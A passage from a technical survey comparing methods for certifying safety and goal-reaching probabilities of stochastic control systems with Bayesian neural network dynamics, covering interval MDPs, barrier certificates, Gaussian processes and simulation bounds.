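The last term is the posterior probability of the weights that no interval covers. These weights might send the system anywhere, so they count in full towards every upper limit. If the missing 0.3 in the example consists of such weights, the unsafe region has an upper limit of at least 0.3, and the interval MDP also gives 0.7. It can give 0.85 only if the intervals cover almost all the weights. In that case, crediting each weight interval separately would also give 0.85, apart from the noise factor.

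With a finite list of networks, the last term disappears once the program has tested them all. Gaussian noise still keeps the upper limits above zero, but this lowers the bound only slightly, for example from 0.85 to 0.845 if the low-valued cells and the unsafe region have a combined upper limit of 0.01. Solving the minimisation for each network and then averaging the results is better than averaging the limits first, because averaged limits allow distributions worse than any mixture of the individual networks' worst cases.

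### Networks with fixed weights

Adams and colleagues build an interval MDP for systems with Gaussian noise and a finite number of actions, where each action has its own network with a single trained weight vector. For each cell, linear bound propagation gives a box that contains all the network's outputs from that cell. The probability of landing in another cell, calculated without discarding any noise, is a product of differences between error functions, one difference for each dimension. This probability is smallest when the output is as far as possible from the other cell's centre and largest when it is as close as possible, so the program only has to evaluate a few points of the box.

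They report three case studies, all run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| State dimensions | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Actions | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The five-dimensional system is larger than the puck system, and its network is much deeper. A uniform grid with the same number of cells would have fewer than seven divisions per dimension, so the result depends on refining the grid only where needed.

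The interval MDP also gives an upper bound on the probability of success. Adams and colleagues use both bounds to sort the starting states in the car example into those that succeed with probability at least 0.95, those that do not, and those that are undecided. The BNN recursion gives only lower bounds, so it cannot identify states in the second group. The interval MDP also handles more complex tasks, such as visiting two regions while avoiding obstacles.

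However, fixed weights leave out the uncertainty that a BNN is meant to represent.

*Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite case, where the equations of motion are known but the noise distribution is not. The method estimates limits on the transition probabilities from noise samples, so the limits hold only with a stated confidence. It also needs control inputs that, without noise, would steer every state in a cell exactly to the centre of some other cell. The puck does not meet this condition in a single step, because two force components cannot set four state coordinates.

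*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does not use probabilities. It computes sets that contain every state reachable from a box of starting states, working forward without a grid, for systems with up to 72 dimensions. Adding a noise box at each step would turn such a set into a probability bound for a fixed network. Over ten steps in 72 dimensions, all the noise stays within four standard deviations with probability 0.955. But overestimates of the reachable set can build up from step to step, unlike in the backward recursion.

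### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function bounds the probability of leaving a safe set without computing a value for each cell. It is a function $B$ that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Let $b_0$ be its largest value on the set of starting states, and let $\beta\ge0$ be a limit on how much its expected value can rise in one step from any safe state. Then

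$$\Pr[\text{the system leaves the safe set within } N \text{ steps}]\le b_0+N\beta .$$

The bound follows from stopping each trajectory when it becomes unsafe. The expected value of $B$ starts at no more than $b_0$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $b_0+N\beta$. The final value of $B$ is at least 1 on every failed trajectory and at least 0 on every other, so the probability of failure is also at most $b_0+N\beta$.

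This takes little work for the random walk on which the noise box failed. The function $B(x)=x^2$ is at least 1 outside the safe set, which runs from −1 to 1, and at most $0.25^2=0.0625$ at the start. Each step raises its expected value by the variance of the noise, $0.1^2=0.01$. The probability of failure is therefore at most $0.0625+10\times0.01=0.1625$, so the system stays safe for all ten steps with probability at least 0.8375, compared with a true value of 0.988.

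More complicated functions hardly improve on this. The best bound Laurenti and Lahijanian found with polynomial barriers of degree up to 16 was 0.8386, and a neural-network barrier gave 0.802. Their polynomial search returned only 0.001 for degree 2 and 0.8275 for degree 4, so it must have missed $x^2$. Using the indicator of the unsafe set as the barrier gives no guarantee. A state at the edge of the safe set has about an even chance of leaving in one step, so $\beta$ is about 0.5 and the bound on the probability of failure after ten steps is about 5.

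### Two approximations of one recursion

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barriers and finite abstractions, such as interval MDPs, approximate the same dynamic programme. The exact recursion starts from the indicator of the unsafe set and averages over the next state at each backward step. A finite abstraction replaces the value function with one number per cell, taken from the worst state in the cell. A barrier replaces the indicator with a larger, smoother function, and each backward step with the addition of the constant $\beta$.

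The difference in accuracy comes from that constant, which is set by the worst state in the whole safe set but applies at every step, even for trajectories that never go near that state. Barrier bounds therefore do not generally converge to the true probability, while bounds from finite abstractions do as the cells shrink. The abstraction needs more computation because it solves a small optimisation problem for every cell and time step, while a barrier requires solving only one problem, which may be hard. Both approaches need more computation as the number of dimensions grows.

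The BNN recursion belongs with the finite abstractions, but it lacks the transition limits behind their convergence result.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

A barrier that bounds the probability of leaving a safe set is not enough for the puck, which also has to reach the goal. Here the inequalities have to point the other way. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate function $R_i$ for each number $i$ of remaining steps. In its simplest form, the certificate has to satisfy

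- $R_i\le1$ in the goal and $R_i\le0$ at unsafe states,
- $R_0\le0$ at safe states outside the goal,
- $R_i(x)\le\mathbb E[R_{i-1}(\bar x)\mid x]+\beta_i$ at safe states outside the goal, where $\bar x$ is the next state and $\beta_i\ge0$.

The probability of success from $x$ is then at least $R_N(x)-\sum_i\beta_i$. The table of certified values for a BNN satisfies these conditions with every $\beta_i=0$, so it is a certificate of this kind that is constant on each cell. Mazouz and colleagues search for polynomial certificates instead. A polynomial that is zero throughout an unsafe region is zero everywhere, so they let the polynomial slightly exceed its limits and subtract the excess from the bound.

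Using a separate function for each step can give a much higher bound. For an aircraft model with three state dimensions and a horizon of 30 steps, a single polynomial of degree 24 gave a bound of 0.70 in about 7 minutes. Separate polynomials of degree 6 gave 0.99, the same as the success rate in simulations, in about 19 minutes. For a model of the temperatures in three rooms over ten steps, separate functions raised the bound from 0.05 to 0.74, but computing the higher bound took about 100 minutes. The dynamics in these tests are linear or polynomial. Mazouz and colleagues suggest using convex relaxations to extend the method to other systems, but a BNN would also require bounding the average of $R_{i-1}$ over the posterior.

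At least one of the reported bounds appears to be too high. In a one-dimensional test, each step multiplies the state by 0.75 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. The system starts between 1.8 and 1.9 and has ten steps to land between 0.7 and 1.0. It jumps over this target about 9 percent of the time and then rarely returns, so the true probability is about 0.91. The reported lower bounds are 0.98 and 0.99. The theorem requires every state outside the safe set and the target to count as unsafe, but the unsafe set in this test runs only from 3.0 to 3.3, which leaves the certificate unconstrained at states below 0.7.

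In their introduction, Mazouz and colleagues wrongly group the BNN method with continuous certificates that are limited to infinite horizons. The BNN method uses a finite horizon and a partition. They compare their own certificates with two other certificate methods but do not test the BNN method.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) also derives conditions for a finite horizon from dynamic programming, but uses a single function $v$ for all time steps. In the simplest case, $v$ is at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 elsewhere, and its expected value falls by at most $c$ per step. The probability of success from $x$ within $N$ steps is then at least $v(x)-Nc$. On a one-dimensional system with a true probability of 0.771, the general version gave higher bounds than an earlier method, though the gap narrowed as the polynomial degree rose. The search for $v$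 requires polynomial dynamics.

For problems without a time limit, the choice of certificate conditions matters more. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, note that some certificates require a positive probability of staying safe forever. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, every trajectory eventually leaves, so these certificates can never prove a positive probability. Others assume a set that the system cannot leave, but under Gaussian noise the system can leave any bounded set. Two of the conditions they compare avoid both requirements. For a single starting state, suitable functions then exist for any threshold below the true probability, but a program still has to find them. In two examples, a search for small neural-network certificates failed under every condition they tried.

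A bound without a time limit cannot replace the BNN bound, since a system that is sure to reach the goal eventually may take longer than $N$ steps. The BNN bound, however, still holds when the time limit is removed. If the puck reaches the goal within 50 steps with probability at least 0.8, it also reaches it eventually with at least that probability.

### Gaussian-process dynamics

A Gaussian process needs no weight intervals because its prediction from a known state is Gaussian. Bounds on the mean and variance over a cell then give bounds on the transition probabilities through error functions, much as for a fixed network. Jackson and colleagues used Gaussian-process regression to build interval models in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2021).

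The earlier one-dimensional example shows what this can gain. Since $f^w(x)=wx$ and the weight is normal, the model is also a simple Gaussian process. The next state has mean $0.4x$ and variance $(0.05x)^2+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is about 0.019. With two steps left and the same wide cells, the lower bounds are:

| Cell | BNN recursion, interval by interval | Interval model |
|---|---|---|
| $[1,2)$ | 0.985 | 0.999 |
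| $[2,3)$ | 0.918 | 0.978 |
| $[3,4)$ | 0.880 | 0.955 |

For $[2,3)$, the limits allow at most 0.907 of the probability to go to $[1,2)$ and almost none to worse cells, so the rest has to reach the goal. With one step left, $[1,2)$ has value 0.975, so the bound is $0.093+0.907\times0.975\approx0.978$.

A Gaussian process would be a reasonable model for the puck. The puck's dynamics are smooth, and its training data contain at most 7,500 transitions, which an ordinary computer can handle without approximation. A BNN makes more sense for larger data sets or for predictions with two separate peaks, which a Gaussian cannot represent. Using a Gaussian process would still leave the problem of fresh draws at every step.

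### When the policy is the BNN

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner and colleagues (2021) study a BNN policy for a system with known dynamics. They look for a set of weights that keeps the system safe forever, and train a second network as the safety certificate. They then change the posterior to reject sampled weights outside this set.

Lechner and colleagues turn a partial certificate into a full guarantee by never using policy weights outside the certified set. This does not work for a BNN model of the dynamics, because excluding weights from the model does not stop the real system from behaving as those weights predict. Their result also covers only safety, so it does not show that the system reaches a goal.

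### Simulation with a confidence interval

For a single starting state, simulation takes much less computation. Suppose a program simulates 10,000 independent trajectories of the puck and 9,400 succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability under the model is at least 0.925 with 99 percent confidence. The simulation needs at most 500,000 network evaluations for a horizon of 50 steps, compared with about 38 billion for the search over forces. The 0.015 gap between this bound and the observed success rate does not grow with the horizon or the number of state dimensions. The simulation can also keep the weights fixed throughout each trajectory, which the backward recursion cannot do.

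Simulation is practical even for many starting states. With 10,000 trajectories from the centre of each of the puck's 30,625 cells, subtracting 0.027 from each estimated probability gives lower bounds that all hold together with 99 percent confidence. This takes about 15 billion evaluations, fewer than the search over forces requires.

But these bounds hold only at the cell centres. Drawing random starting states from a cell estimates the average success probability over the cell, not a lower bound for every state in it. Suppose 1 percent of the states in a cell always fail and the rest always succeed. The correct lower bound for the whole cell is then 0. A simulation with 300 random starting states has about a 5 percent chance of including no failing states, and even if it includes some, the estimated success rate will be near 0.99.

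### Choosing a method

| Method | Model it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| BNN recursion | BNN with Gaussian noise | Lower bound for every state in a cell |
| Interval MDP | Known limits on transition probabilities | Lower and upper bounds for every state in a cell |
| Polynomial certificate | Usually polynomial dynamics | Lower bound for a set of starting states |
| Simulation | Any model that can produce trajectories | Bounds for one starting state, with a stated confidence |

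If the starting state is known, simulation is the best choice unless the application requires certainty. It is also a sensible first check before using any other method, because a policy that often fails in simulation cannot have a high valid lower bound.

For a whole region of starting states, the best method depends on the model. An interval MDP is preferable when enough data make weight uncertainty negligible, or when a Gaussian process fits the dynamics well. Polynomial certificates suit systems with simple equations, especially if a fine grid would take too much computation. The BNN recursion is most useful when weight uncertainty matters, the state has few dimensions and the goal is only a few steps away. It works best with a finite list of networks, but such a list also makes an interval MDP possible. The interval MDP would avoid discarding noise but require bounds on many more transitions.

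There is no published direct comparison to settle this last choice. Laurenti and Lahijanian compared barriers with interval models only on the random walk, whose dynamics are known. Nobody has reported results for the BNN recursion and an interval MDP on the same posterior, or for a BNN and a Gaussian process trained on the same puck data.
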